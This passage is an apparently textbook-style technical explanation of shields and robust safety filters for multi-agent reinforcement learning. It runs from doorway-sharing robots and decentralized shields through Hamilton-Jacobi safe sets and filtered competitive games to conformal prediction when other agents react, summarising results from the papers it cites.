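The doorway robots can stop immediately, so the calculation deletes only the state where both are in the doorway. Heavier robots might roll one cell further after every "go". The calculation would also delete the state where both are one cell from the doorway and still rolling, because no action could keep them apart. The shield would have to hold one of them back a step earlier.

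For the light robots, the shield allows these joint actions:

| Joint action (A, B) | Both robots before the doorway | A in the doorway, B before it |
|---|---|---|
| wait, wait | allowed | allowed |
| go, wait | allowed | allowed |
| wait, go | allowed | blocked |
| go, go | blocked | blocked, because A may slip and still be there |

If the robots propose a blocked pair, the shield has to substitute another. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) describes a shield that picks a safe joint action that changes as few robots' choices as possible, so "go, go" becomes "go, wait" or "wait, go". The robot whose choice was changed also receives a penalty, which teaches it to stop proposing such moves. Koenighofer and colleagues call this approach post-shielding. In pre-shielding, the learner gets the list of allowed actions first and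 chooses from it.

### Learning under a shield

The calculation uses the rule and the model but not the robots' policies. The state therefore stays in $W$ throughout training, whatever actions the policies propose, as in the proof by Hsu and colleagues for a single filtered robot. Algorithms for several simultaneous learners are not generally guaranteed to converge to good policies, so shielded robots will not collide but may learn poor routes.

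Penalties alone do not achieve this. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues trained pairs of simulated agents to cross four grid maps and kept raising the penalty for a collision. Agents that learned independently still collided, and on two maps they avoided the penalty by giving up on reaching their targets. Agents using a better learning algorithm, which takes the other agent into account when conflicts arise, still averaged between 0.2 and 0.9 collisions in tests after 1,000 training episodes. With a shield, these agents had no collisions and also found shorter routes on three of the four maps, with the average on one map falling from 43 steps to 28.

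The argument depends on the guarantee being absolute. Some shields tolerate a small risk. They allow an action if the chance of a violation over the next few steps would stay below a limit, provided the robot acted as safely as possible afterwards. Koenighofer and colleagues give an example in which the limit is 10 per cent over four steps, and a policy meets it by taking a certain risky action at most once. The shield evaluates each step separately, so it allows the risky action every time. A policy that learns to take it every time exceeds the limit, even though the shield allowed each step.

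### Why the joint shield does not split

The doorway shield receives both proposals before either robot moves, which requires instant communication. The computation needed to build it also grows exponentially with the number of robots, and ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute one for more than two agents on their maps. Designers would therefore like each robot to have its own shield.

When A is in the doorway, this is easy. A may go or wait, and B must wait whatever A does, so each robot can apply its own half of the rule. When both robots are before the doorway, the allowed set is

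$$S=\{(\text{wait},\text{wait}),\ (\text{go},\text{wait}),\ (\text{wait},\text{go})\}.$$

"Go" is safe for each robot only if the other waits. If each robot's own shield allows every action in this list, both shields allow "go" and the robots can collide. If each shield allows only actions that are safe whatever the other robot does, both robots must wait forever. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) uses an example with the same structure to show how such caution can rule out a team's best joint action.

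To make progress without communicating at that moment, one robot must be free to choose while the other waits. The available methods differ mainly in when the waiting robot is chosen and how much the robots must communicate.

### One shield for each region

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues' own remedy, factored shielding, is to compute a separate shield for each region of the map. To cross a border, a robot requests to leave one shield and join the next, and it moves only if both accept. Otherwise it stays where it is, and the software computes each shield so that staying is safe. At the doorway, the shield in charge of that cell would receive two requests to enter and refuse at least one.

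The decision therefore happens at run time. At every step, the shields need the robots' positions and proposed actions, and their outputs have to be reconciled. The designer must also divide the map by hand and set the maximum number of robots each shield can handle.

With four agents moving through open space, a number that the central shield could not handle, factored shields prevented every collision over 20,000 training episodes. Without shields, the agents collided about 207 times in one layout and 14,419 times in another. In the second layout, the unshielded agents also earned more reward, so preventing collisions reduced performance. The borders between shields can also lower reward. On one of the two-agent maps, the average reward was 38 under factored shields and 74 under a central one. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest that delays from switching shields can lead to worse policies.

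### Settling the right of way in advance

The robots don't need to communicate if the designer decides in advance which one waits. In *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022) split a central shield into one for each robot, subject to two conditions. Any combination of individually allowed actions must be safe, and each robot must be able to work out the shield's next state without knowing what the others did. The second condition matters when the safety rule depends on past events, because robots that disagree about what just happened could apply different parts of the rule.

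Their algorithm starts from one safe joint action in each state and tries to add individual actions one at a time. At the doorway it might start from "wait, wait". Adding "go" for A creates one new combination, "go, wait", which is safe, so A may go. Adding "go" for B would then create "wait, go" and "go, go". Because "go, go" is unsafe, the algorithm rejects "go" for B altogether. A now has the right of way, but B would have it if the algorithm had considered B first.

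B may still have to wait for a long time. If A stops beside the doorway and never crosses, B's shield keeps blocking it.

On four grid maps, two agents each had five possible moves, giving 25 joint actions per state. The central shield allowed an average of 23.30 of these, and the individual shields allowed 22.07. The individual shields are more restrictive only when the agents are near each other, so the average understates how much they restrict the agents at a doorway. Both kinds of shield prevented every violation. Rewards were mostly similar, and the largest gap on any map was 80.3 with individual shields against 88.4 with a central one.

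Melcer and colleagues also tested agents with momentum that could see each other's positions but not their speeds. Without shields, these agents broke the rule 115.7 times on average in 100 test episodes with random starts. With shields, they never broke it, because the shields inferred speed from successive positions. This method requires both agents to have the same safety-relevant information and each to use its own part of the shield.

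### Relying on what others guarantee

A central shield can be split up only if it can be computed first. In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) instead compute the individual shields directly, using a method from software verification called assume-guarantee reasoning. The designer orders the agents and states what each one guarantees. Each agent's shield can then rely on the guarantees of the agents before it.

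At the doorway, B could guarantee never to enter until A is through. A's shield relies on this and allows "go".

Their main example is a line of cars, each of which must keep the gap to the car in front above zero and below 200 metres. A car's shield cannot guarantee this alone, because the car behind might hit it, and in the model a damaged car stops and can no longer control its gap. The rear car has nobody behind it, so its shield can guarantee that it won't hit the car in front. That car's shield can then assume that nothing will hit it from behind, and so on up the line. Fixing the order prevents circular reasoning, in which two agents each count as safe only because the other does.

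Brorholt and colleagues tried to compute a central shield for three cars with a maximum gap of 200 metres, but stopped after 12 hours with less than 3 per cent of the work done. When they reduced the maximum gap to 50 metres, the central shield took 78 minutes to compute and the individual shields took 3 seconds. At 200 metres, one individual shield took 6.5 seconds, and they reused it for every controlled car in a line of ten.

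The cars do not communicate on the road. The designer has to supply the guarantees by hand. Brorholt and colleagues call this "an art", although suitable guarantees were easy to find in their examples. For instance, in a simulated chemical plant with ten production units, each unit could rely on its suppliers not to run dry.

They also trained the cars to follow closely, with a penalty equal to the sum of the gaps. Shielded cars that learned one after another had a penalty of 26,435, compared with 71,871 for cars that chose at random. The best unshielded team got its penalty down to 16,854 by driving very close together, which risked a crash.

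### Choosing among contracts

A fixed order is awkward when each robot has to rely on the other. Adalat and colleagues use contracts that can be circular. A contract gives every agent an obligation, and each agent's shield may assume that all the others meet theirs. The software checks the whole contract at once to avoid circular reasoning in the proof. It first confirms that the obligations together imply the safety rule. Then it works backwards as before, but keeps a state only if it can give each agent its own list of suitable actions. Every combination of one action from each list must meet all the obligations and lead to another state it has kept.

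For the doorway, a designer could have the software certify two contracts, one in which A yields and one in which B yields. The robots try each for a block of training episodes, then favour whichever has recently earned the team more reward, but occasionally return to the other. If A carries the urgent parcels, they will probably settle on the contract in which B yields. Trying both contracts is safe because both are certified and the robots switch only between episodes.

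During training, the robots have to agree on the current contract and may also exchange their average rewards. After training, they don't need to communicate as long as each can work out its own allowed actions from what it observes.

Adalat and colleagues tested this on six simulated tasks. In three of them, individual shields that guard against anything the other agents might do could not enforce the safety rule. In one of these three tasks, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third runs through, and the runner must always have a way back. An individual shield never lets the runner through, because a holder might step off. If a contract obliges the holders to stay until the runner reaches the goal, the shield can let the runner through.

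Where ordinary individual shields did exist, contracts led to higher rewards, close to those of a team under central control, although each result comes from only three training runs. The software has to search for usable contracts. It certified 22 of 12,001 candidates for a line of cars and 390 of 4,097 for a foraging task. The robots can choose only from the contracts found, so the best safe behaviour may not be available to them.

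### When robots see different things

Suppose a solid wall between the rooms prevents B from seeing whether A is waiting on the other side. B's shield can then allow only actions that are safe in every situation B might be in.

*Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) gives an example with two agents. They must choose the same action in one state and opposite actions in another, but only agent 1 can tell the states apart. This works if agent 2 always takes the same action and agent 1 adapts to it. The reverse fails because agent 2 doesn't know which state they are in. Melcer and colleagues use a logical constraint solver to find an assignment like this for all states at once. No algorithm can solve every case of the general problem, so theirs sometimes reports failure when a shield does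 exist.

They tested it on agents that had to keep moving in the dark, each with a flashlight that needed time to recharge. The shields prevented all violations, but memory strongly affected rewards. On a small grid with a recharge time of five steps, agents whose shields used only the current observation averaged a reward of −20.6. Adding memory of one earlier step raised this to 56.0, compared with 81.6 under a central shield with full information.

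Yang and Yoshida (2026) give shields a longer memory in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. The designer describes which states may follow which, and each robot's shield tracks every situation that fits what the robot has observed so far. The shield allows only actions that are acceptable in all of those situations. If the floor were not slippery, even blind robots could share a doorway this way by counting steps and following a timetable.

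In simulations on a 4-by-4 grid with nine obstacles, two agents that moved at random collided in 72.7 per cent of runs. A cautious shield prevented all collisions, but the agents reached their targets in only about 5 per cent of runs. A more permissive shield also prevented all collisions and let them reach their targets in 92.9 per cent of runs, when each agent could see two cells around it.

With three agents that could see only one cell around them, the permissive shield ran out of safe actions in 41.4 per cent of runs because it lacked information. Yang and Yoshida count these cases of infeasibility separately from collisions, of which there were none, but a real robot would still have to do something when it had no safe action left. When the agents could see two cells, the failure rate fell to 2.2 per cent.

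### An agent without a shield

All these methods give a guarantee to the team, not to each robot separately. Melcer and colleagues state in the 2024 paper that their software produces a protocol and that they assume all agents follow it. If somebody switches off B's shield at the doorway, A can follow its own shield exactly and still collide with B.

If B is a person, or another company's robot, the designer has to treat B's choices as the environment's moves in the game. If the model lets a person step into the doorway at any time, A can't enter while someone is standing beside the doorway, because that person might step in too. Someone who stops there to make a phone call can hold A up indefinitely, which is the freezing robot problem again.

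The designer could instead assume that people let a robot go first once it has started to move. A can then cross, but its safety depends on people's behavior, which may change with experience, as the cyclist's did.

Another agent's learning therefore matters only if it leads to behaviour outside the model. The front car in Brorholt and colleagues' line of cars has no shield. In their simulation it brakes, coasts or accelerates at random, but the other cars' shields allow for any sequence of these three choices. The guarantee would still hold if the front car's driver learned to brake much more often, but not if the driver learned to brake harder than the 2 metres per second squared in the model. At 4 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 20 metres per second stops in 50 metres, while a follower that can brake at only 2 needs 100, so a gap that the shield had approved could be too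 short.

The model can also be wrong when every agent has a shield. Writing a model by hand is difficult even for very simple worlds. For the 2022 experiments with two agents on a grid, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis went through several versions with "subtle but serious bugs" before they had an accurate one. Their paper *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* presents a way to learn shields without being given a model or a safety rule, for cooperating agents that can observe everything.

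## Can a filter stay valid whatever the others do?

The shields in Brorholt and colleagues' line of cars worked against any pattern of braking within the model's limits because the software treated the front car as an opponent in a game. Engineers use the same idea for robots that move continuously. The robot then stays safe whatever the other agents do within stated limits, which is the strongest guarantee a filter can have among other agents.

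### The safety game

The robust safe set contains every state from which the ego agent can stay out of the failure set whatever the other agents do. It is the largest safe set, $\Omega^*$, when $D$ includes every action available to those agents.

For the delivery robot and the cyclist, we can write this set down. Suppose the robot can only drive forwards or brake, and the cyclist may ride at any speed up to 8 metres per second. At speed $v$, the robot needs $v/2$ seconds and $v^2/4$ metres to stop, and the cyclist can cover $4v$ metres in that time. With $d$ for the gap between them,

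$$\Omega^*=\{(d,v):\ d\ \ge\ 4v+v^2/4\}.$$

This again gives 9 metres at 2 metres per second, but only 4.25 metres at 1 metre per second. At 2 metres per second with a gap of 8 metres, nothing has gone wrong yet, but a cyclist at full speed can already force a collision. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) calls this the fundamental problem of safety-critical control: an action that breaks no rule now can lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable.

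Most robots are too complicated for a formula like this, so engineers compute the set by solving a game. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, use the example of two aircraft that must stay five miles apart. One is the ego agent, which tries to keep its distance, and the calculation treats the other as if it were trying to get closer. Let $g(x)$ be the safety margin in state $x$, here the distance between the aircraft minus five miles, so that $g$ is negative in the failure set. The value of the game, $V(x)$, is the smallest margin that will ever occur if both sides play as well as possible. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, write it as

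$$V(x)=\min\Big\{\,g(x),\ \max_{u}\,\min_{d\in D}\,V\big(f(x,u,d)\big)\Big\}.$$

This is the Isaacs equation, in which $d$ again stands for the other agent's action. For each action $u$, the calculation finds the most harmful response, then picks the action whose worst response does the least harm. The outer minimum includes the present margin because a violation now counts too. The robust safe set consists of the states where $V(x)\ge 0$. For the delivery robot, $V$ is $d-4v-v^2/4$, where $d$ is instead the current distance to the cyclist. If the robot braked now and the cyclist rode straight at it, $V$ is the gap that would remain when the robot came to rest.

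The order of the maximum and the minimum matters because it lets the other agent see the ego agent's action before responding. Suppose a robot can pass someone in a corridor on the left or the right. If both choose at the same moment, the robot can pick a side at random and get past about half the time, but if the person sees the robot's choice first, they can block it every time. Choosing actions at random therefore does not enlarge the robust safe set.

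Engineers try to describe the game with as few state variables as possible, because each extra one makes the computation much larger. *Prediction-Based Reachability for Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Driving* (2020) treats a human-driven car as the pursuer and a robot car as the evader. It describes the pair by their relative motion, since a collision depends on how close the cars are, not where they are on the road.

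Once $V$ is known, the filter can allow a proposed action if $V$ would stay non-negative after the worst response. Suppose the delivery robot checks every tenth of a second and is travelling at 2 metres per second, 10 metres from the cyclist. If it keeps its speed, the gap shrinks to 9 metres at worst, so the filter lets it continue. If the cyclist actually rides at 4 metres per second, the gap at the next check is 9.4 metres. The filter then makes the robot brake, because another step at full speed could reduce the gap to 8.4 metres.

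The switch from driving to braking is abrupt. Oh and colleagues show that $V$ can also serve as a control barrier function, which allows a smoother correction. The filter then requires

$$\min_{d\in D}V\big(f(x,u,d)\big)\ \ge\ \beta\big(V(x)\big),$$

where $\beta$ is an increasing function with $\beta(0)=0$ and $\beta(r)\le r$. With $\beta(r)=0.9\,r$, for example, the value may fall by at most a tenth in one step. Some action always satisfies this condition inside $\Omega^*$, because by the Isaacs equation the best fallback action keeps $V$ at least at its present level. Barrier functions designed by hand usually cover only part of the robust safe set, while this one covers all of it.

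### Why the guarantee survives learning

Learning changes which actions an agent chooses, but the guarantee covers every sequence of actions within $D$. Even if a cyclist has met the robot 500 times and read its source code, any plan the cyclist makes produces a sequence of speeds between 0 and 8 metres per second, and the robot can stay safe against all such sequences.

Bansal and colleagues make a similar point about disturbances such as wind. Wind does not react to an aircraft's controls, but whatever the pilot does, one of the possible gusts is the worst for that choice. Modelling the wind as an opponent that sees the pilot's choice covers that gust. The guarantee is the same whether the worst action comes from chance or from years of practice.

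Filters that rely on other agents to share the work of avoidance are not guaranteed to stay valid whatever those agents do. Robust filters have that guarantee, but it covers only safety, so the cyclist can still delay the robot every morning.

The guarantee is weaker if the robot narrows $D$ as it learns about the others. Oh and colleagues warn in *Safety with Agency* that methods of this kind often lead to higher failure rates. *Deception Game* (2023) describes an adversary that acts to shift the robot's predictions and then intercepts the robot. The paper proposes making the robot's learning part of the game, so that the worst case includes an opponent who tries to mislead the robot. With this method, the robot yielded to the adversary and reached its target safely.

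### What can still break it

The limits on the others' actions may be wrong. If the cyclist has an electric bike that can reach 12 metres per second, a robot that starts to brake at 9 metres is hit after about 0.68 seconds, while it is still moving at 0.65 metres per second.

Designers usually set these limits from expert knowledge or estimate them from data. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, study the problem for robots that use a world model to predict the results of their actions from camera images. In their example, a robot arm slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The egg may land well or flip over, depending on its mass and the amount of oil on the spatula, neither of which the robot can observe. A filter that relies on the model's ordinary prediction can overestimate safety. If the filter guards against every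 outcome the model can generate, including physically impossible ones, it becomes too cautious.

The filter searches for the worst plausible outcome, using past prediction errors to determine what counts as plausible. In tests on a real robot arm, it reduced the failure rate from 44 to 13 per cent. Unlike an object such as an egg, however, a cyclist might look for ways around the filter's limits.

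A robot may also start outside the safe set $\Omega^*$. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that no fixed policy can then guarantee safety with certainty. If some policy could, every state it might reach would be safe too. Adding those states to $\Omega^*$ would give a larger safe set, which is impossible because $\Omega^*$ is already the largest.

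This can easily happen on a street. If a cyclist comes out of a side road 4 metres ahead, a robot travelling at 2 metres per second is already outside the safe set when it first sees them. To keep its guarantee, the robot has to assume that a cyclist is about to come out of the hidden side road, and pass the road at no more than about 0.94 metres per second.

Sensing errors have a similar effect, because the filter calculates from the measured state. Suppose the robot may overestimate the gap by half a metre and its measurement may be a tenth of a second old. The real gap could have shrunk by another metre in that time, so the robot needs a measured gap of 10.5 metres instead of 9. *Physical AI* adds that switching to a fallback also takes time, so the designer has to allow for that delay. These corrections work only if the designer knows how large the errors can get.

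The last problem is that the filter itself may be an approximation. Engineers cannot solve the Isaacs equation exactly for a walking robot, so they train neural networks to approximate the solution. One network controls the robot, another plays the adversary, and each improves against the other. The resulting adversary may be only locally the worst, meaning that no small change to it would do more harm, but a very different attack might.

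Oh and colleagues (2026) tested such filters on a simulated four-legged robot with 36 state variables. The adversary could push the robot's body at any point and in any direction with a force of up to 50 newtons, and a trial counted as a failure if the body came too close to the ground. Without a filter, the robot stayed safe in 16 per cent of 50 trials. A filter that switched to a fallback at the last moment raised this to 38 per cent, and the smoother filter based on $V$ raised it to 100 per cent. Oh and colleagues attribute the difference between the filters partly to timing, since a last-minute intervention leaves little room for errors in the learned value function.

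The 100 per cent result needs some caution. The smoother filter checks an action by using a trained network to predict the worst push, and the same network chose the pushes in the test, so the filter was tested against the attack it was designed for. A separate test on a simulated pendulum used the most harmful disturbance calculated for each finished filter, and every filter kept the pendulum safe in all 20 runs. But that calculation is feasible because the pendulum has only two state variables.

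### What a perfect filter costs a single agent

A perfect filter is an exact least-restrictive filter. It leaves an action unchanged if that action keeps the state in $\Omega^*$, and otherwise replaces it with one that does. Oh and colleagues prove in the 2025 paper that, for a single learning agent, a perfect filter does not reduce long-run performance compared with the best policy that never causes a violation. Many engineers expect any filter to reduce performance, because it takes options away from the policy.

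In reinforcement learning, an agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of its future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. Let $r(x,u)$ be the reward for action $u$ in state $x$, $J(x')$ the best return available from the next state, and $\lambda$ a discount factor below 1. With the perfect filter $\phi$ in place, the agent maximises over all proposals, but only filtered actions reach the motors:

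$$\max_{u}\Big[r\big(x,\phi(x,u)\big)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,J(x')\Big]\;=\;\max_{u\ \text{safe}}\Big[r(x,u)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,J(x')\Big].$$

The two sides are equal because the filter can output every safe action and no others. An agent that learns the best policy behind the filter, and keeps the filter afterwards, therefore does as well as one that searches directly among safe policies. As under a shield, it also stays safe throughout training, and learning algorithms that would converge without the filter still converge with it. Because the filter does not depend on the task, engineers can build it once and use it for many tasks.

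Oh and colleagues tested this with a simulated car that had to reach a goal among pillars, or drive quickly around a circle inside a square wall. One filter simulated the fallback policy before allowing each action and prevented all violations in five training runs for each task. Another relied on a learned value function and let some violations through, though fewer than with no filter. Both filtered versions got at least as much reward as the unfiltered ones. The simulation-based filter also sped up learning on the circle task, probably by preventing crashes that would have taught the car little.

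Caution can still reduce the filtered agent's performance, because the theorem compares the agent with the best safe policy, which may itself perform poorly if $D$ is broad. For the delivery robot on a busy path, the best safe policy may be to freeze.

The proof also assumes that the robot's environment follows the same rules throughout training, which is not true when other agents learn. Safety still holds if their new behaviour lies within $D$, but the best way to cross the path may become a bad one within a month. The experiments included no other agents, and the car drove only among walls and pillars.

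### The touchdown game

Wu and colleagues extend the result to two competing players, using the touchdown game described earlier. Each four-legged robot tries to reach the other's end of the field first, and a robot that violates safety loses immediately. In a collision, the robot that was approaching faster is at fault, so there is always exactly one loser. The game is therefore zero-sum and has a value, $V^*$, the result each side can secure with its best policy. In the symmetric version, $V^*$ is zero.

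With that value, we can write the exploitability of a policy $\pi$ as

$$\text{expl}(\pi)=V^*-\min_{\pi'}J(\pi,\pi'),$$

where $J(\pi,\pi')$ is now the expected result of policy $\pi$ against opponent $\pi'$. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing policy alone, so in a game like this both policies have zero exploitability.

The theorem concerns a game in which both players have perfect filters. If their policies form an equilibrium in this filtered game, then the filtered policies also form an equilibrium in the original game, provided that both players choose only among safe policies. Suppose instead that one player could do better by switching to another safe policy. A perfect filter leaves safe actions unchanged, so the player could have made the same gain by using that policy behind the filter. The players' policies would then not have been an equilibrium in the filtered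 game.

The theorem does not cover opponents who take risks. Suppose an opponent sprints along the edge of the field, where a perfect filter would slow it down, and as a result wins eight games in ten but runs off the field in the other two. A perfect filter would still keep the ego robot safe, because the robust safe set accounts for every move the opponent could make, but the ego robot could lose most of the games.

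Wu and colleagues turn the theorem into a two-stage training method. First they train a filter for each robot against an adversary that tries to make it fail, without regard to winning. Then they train the two robots to win with the filters in place. A robot's policy proposes movements for 12 leg joints, and the filter searches for a nearby action that its value function rates as safe. If it finds none, it uses the fallback. The policy gets no extra penalty when the filter intervenes, but it learns from the results which proposals work. About a third of the practice games are against earlier versions of the policies, for variety.

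They compared this method with eight others in simulation. Four trained a single policy to be both safe and competitive, for example by penalising violations or by ending a training game at the first one. The other four added the filter to those same policies only after training. In the symmetric game, the robots trained with their filters won 76.5 per cent of their games and stayed safe in 90.0 per cent. No other method won more than 56.0 per cent.

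Adding the filter only after training improved the other policies' safety much more than it changed their win rates. One of these policies was slightly safer than the robots trained with the filter, at 91.5 per cent, but won only 44.6 per cent of its games. Feints and sudden turns also appeared earlier when robots trained with the filter. Wu and colleagues think this is because the filter stabilised the robots near danger, so training could focus on winning.

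They estimated each policy's exploitability by finding its most successful opponent among the nine methods and recording that opponent's net win rate, which is its wins minus its losses as a share of all games. This rate was 0.11 against robots trained with their filters and ranged from 0.54 to 0.75 against the other methods. If there were no draws, the best opponent would win about 55 per cent of games at a net rate of 0.11 and about 87 per cent at 0.75.

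The pool included policies without filters, so the robots also held up against some opponents that took risks. But Wu and colleagues did not train an opponent to beat the finished policy. Exploitability depends on the best possible opponent, so the true value could be well above 0.11.

They also tested real robots against a human opponent, in a version where one side attacks and the other defends. Each policy played ten games in each role. An attacking robot succeeded if it reached the target line, and a defending robot succeeded if it kept the human from reaching the line before time ran out.

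| Training method | Attacks that succeeded | Safe games as attacker | Defences that succeeded | Safe games as defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter in place during training | 7 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Training game ends at a violation | 5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Fixed penalty for violations | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Limit on expected violations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Penalty that adjusts during training | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

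The defender that was safe in all ten games never stopped the human, because it moved passively across the field and did not contest the attack. The robot trained with its filter did best overall, but it led the next-best policy by only one defence and two attacks, which could easily be luck with ten games per role. The human ran faster against it, reaching an average peak speed of 2.40 metres per second when the robot was defending, compared with 2.07 against the next-best policy. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the robot faced harder opposition.

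None of these tests meets the conditions of the theorem. The filters were learned approximations, and the robots still broke a safety rule in a tenth of the simulated games. The human and some of the simulated opponents had no filter. The experiments are good evidence that a robot should train with the filter it will use later, but they do not show that the finished robot cannot be exploited.

### Making caution cheaper

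Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much reward a robot can lose when its safety filter ignores the task. In 11 simulated tasks, mostly walking and running, an adversary tried to make the robot violate a safety rule or stop making progress. A least-restrictive filter kept violations low, but on one hopping task the robot earned a reward of 1,170, compared with 3,267 for a policy that had learned safety and the task together. The joint policy earned more than the filtered robot on ten of the 11 tasks and practically the same on the other.

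This does not contradict the theorem about perfect filters, because the filters here were approximate. Rao and colleagues also point out that a policy trained without regard to safety keeps triggering the filter. Their own method avoids that conflict and had almost no violations. But they acknowledge that neural approximation breaks forward invariance, so their method has no strict guarantee in practice either. It also has to learn safety again for each new task.

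A team of robots can also limit the drawbacks of worst-case protection by using it only when it leaves them an action to take. *Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems* (Lederer, Noorani and Krause, 2025) proposes a filter for robots that know each other's current states but not what the others are about to do. Each robot first looks for an action that satisfies the team's safety condition whatever the others choose. If at least one robot finds and takes such an action, the whole team meets the condition for that step.

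A robot that cannot find an action that is safe whatever the others do stays close to a policy already known to be safe. The filter calculates how much safety margin that policy leaves unused and divides it equally among the robots. If four robots have 0.4 units of margin to spare, each may depart from the safe policy by an amount that uses at most 0.1. This requires every robot to do the same, but they do not have to agree on when to switch, because either at least one of them has found an action that is safe whatever the others do, or none has and all are staying close to the safe policy.

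The filter is also risk-sensitive, which means that the designer can choose how much weight bad outcomes get when the robots' motion is uncertain. For an uncertain cost $C$, it uses

$$R_b[C]=\frac{1}{b}\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\,bC}\big].$$

Suppose the cost is 10 one time in ten and otherwise zero, so the average is 1. With $b=0.1$ the formula gives about 1.6, with $b=1$ it gives 7.7, and as $b$ grows the result approaches the worst case of 10. In simulations with two to four robots that had to avoid each other, a higher $b$ reduced violations. It hardly affected task performance with two or three robots, but four robots performed worse as $b$ increased.

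The resulting guarantee is probabilistic and weakens with every step. It also depends on a small extra margin, which Lederer and colleagues set to zero in their simulations. With that setting, their formula guarantees nothing beyond the first step, so the only evidence of safety over longer periods comes from the simulations. The method suits only small teams, because each robot needs to know the whole team's state and searching for the others' worst actions quickly gets harder as the team grows.

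Agents outside the team, such as cyclists, create a further difficulty. As long as a robot can find an action that is safe whatever the others do, it doesn't matter who the others are. But in a simulation of two robots pulling a shared load, the search for such an action failed mainly when one robot came close to its safety limit. The robots then had to rely on each other to stay near the safe policy, which a cyclist would not know.

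## Do guarantees based on past data survive when others react?

The delivery robot needed 9 clear metres when its designer allowed for every speed a cyclist could reach, but only 6 when the designer relied on recordings of past cyclists. Conformal prediction lets designers use such recordings and still have a guarantee, at a probability they choose, provided that future encounters resemble the recorded ones. This condition is hard to ensure among people, because they respond to how the robot drives, and using the recordings changes how it drives.

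### A distance taken from past errors

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns past prediction errors into a bound on the next one. Suppose the robot predicts that every cyclist will keep the same speed and direction. The designer records 99 encounters and notes the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions in each. The designer then takes the 90th smallest of these errors, say 1.4 metres. If the robot has to stay at least 1 metre from a cyclist, it stays at least 2.4 metres from the predicted position at every moment. As long as the prediction is off by no more than 1.4 metres, the real distance is at least 1 metre.

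The next error will be 1.4 metres or less with a probability of at least 90 per cent. To see why, add the new error to the 99 old ones. If nothing sets the new encounter apart, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being among the 90 smallest. In general, with $N$ recorded errors and an accepted failure rate $\alpha$, the designer takes the $k$-th smallest error, where

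$$k=\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil .$$

This works for any predictor and any distribution of errors, but a poor predictor leads to a larger distance. With $\alpha=0.05$, it requires at least 19 recordings. With fewer, $k$ is larger than $N$, and no finite distance is sufficient.

The 90 per cent is an average over all the sets of recordings the designer might have collected, and an unlucky set can give too short a distance. To be confident in one particular set, the designer can use a slightly larger error. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) does this by lowering $\alpha$ by $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2N}$, where $\delta$ is the accepted chance of an unlucky set. For 90 per cent coverage with 95 per cent confidence, the designer uses the 939th smallest error instead of the 901st with 1,000 recordings, and the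 198th instead of the 181st with 200.

### Why the recordings go out of date

The argument about the 100 places requires the old and new encounters to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. This holds for a hundred cyclists drawn at random from the same population, but not if the first ninety-nine are weekday commuters and the last is a child on a Sunday afternoon.

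Some changes are not caused by the robot. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) consider changes in traffic density and visibility, which a robot can observe. They train a generative model to produce artificial encounters for the density the robot currently sees, take the quantile of the errors in those encounters, and add a correction for how much the model may differ from reality. This works if the designer can bound that difference.

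An interaction-driven shift is a change in the others' behaviour caused by a change in the ego agent's policy or filter. Suppose the designer recorded the cyclists while the robot was keeping 9 metres away. They had no reason to swerve, so the straight-line prediction had small errors. The designer therefore lets the robot come closer, and now the cyclists do swerve. The designer could record them again and compute a new distance, but the robot would then drive differently, and the cyclists would again change how they ride.

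A distance calibrated on past data can be too short or too long once others react. In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) simulated vehicles that plan around each other's predicted paths. They calibrated the distance once, using data from vehicles that made no allowance for prediction errors. With two vehicles, the accepted chance of the other vehicle being outside its predicted region was 15 per cent, but the actual rate was only 0.3 per cent, so the ego vehicle took needlessly wide detours and sometimes deadlocked. With three vehicles, all using such regions, the accepted rate was 10 per cent and the actual rate was 40.4 per cent.

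### From one radius to the next

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues break this circular dependence by limiting how much the robot's behaviour changes between episodes. In episode $j$, the robot keeps an extra distance $r_j$, the safety radius, from each predicted position. It computes a plan for that radius, carries out the plan many times and records the prediction errors. A quantile of these errors, $q_j$, is the radius that would have been sufficient for this plan. The next plan will be different, so the next radius has to cover $q_j$ plus whatever the change of plan could add to the errors.

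To limit that addition, they assume that others respond in proportion. Let $y_t(\pi)$ be the other agent's position at time $t$ when the robot follows plan $\pi$. Then there is a constant $\beta$ such that

$$\max_t\|y_t(\pi')-y_t(\pi)\|\ \le\ \beta\,\|\pi'-\pi\|,$$

where $\|\pi'-\pi\|$ is the largest difference between the two plans' commands at any moment. The comparison is between the same person with the same intentions in both cases. If this person ends up at most 30 centimetres from where they would have been under the old plan, the prediction error grows by at most 30 centimetres too.

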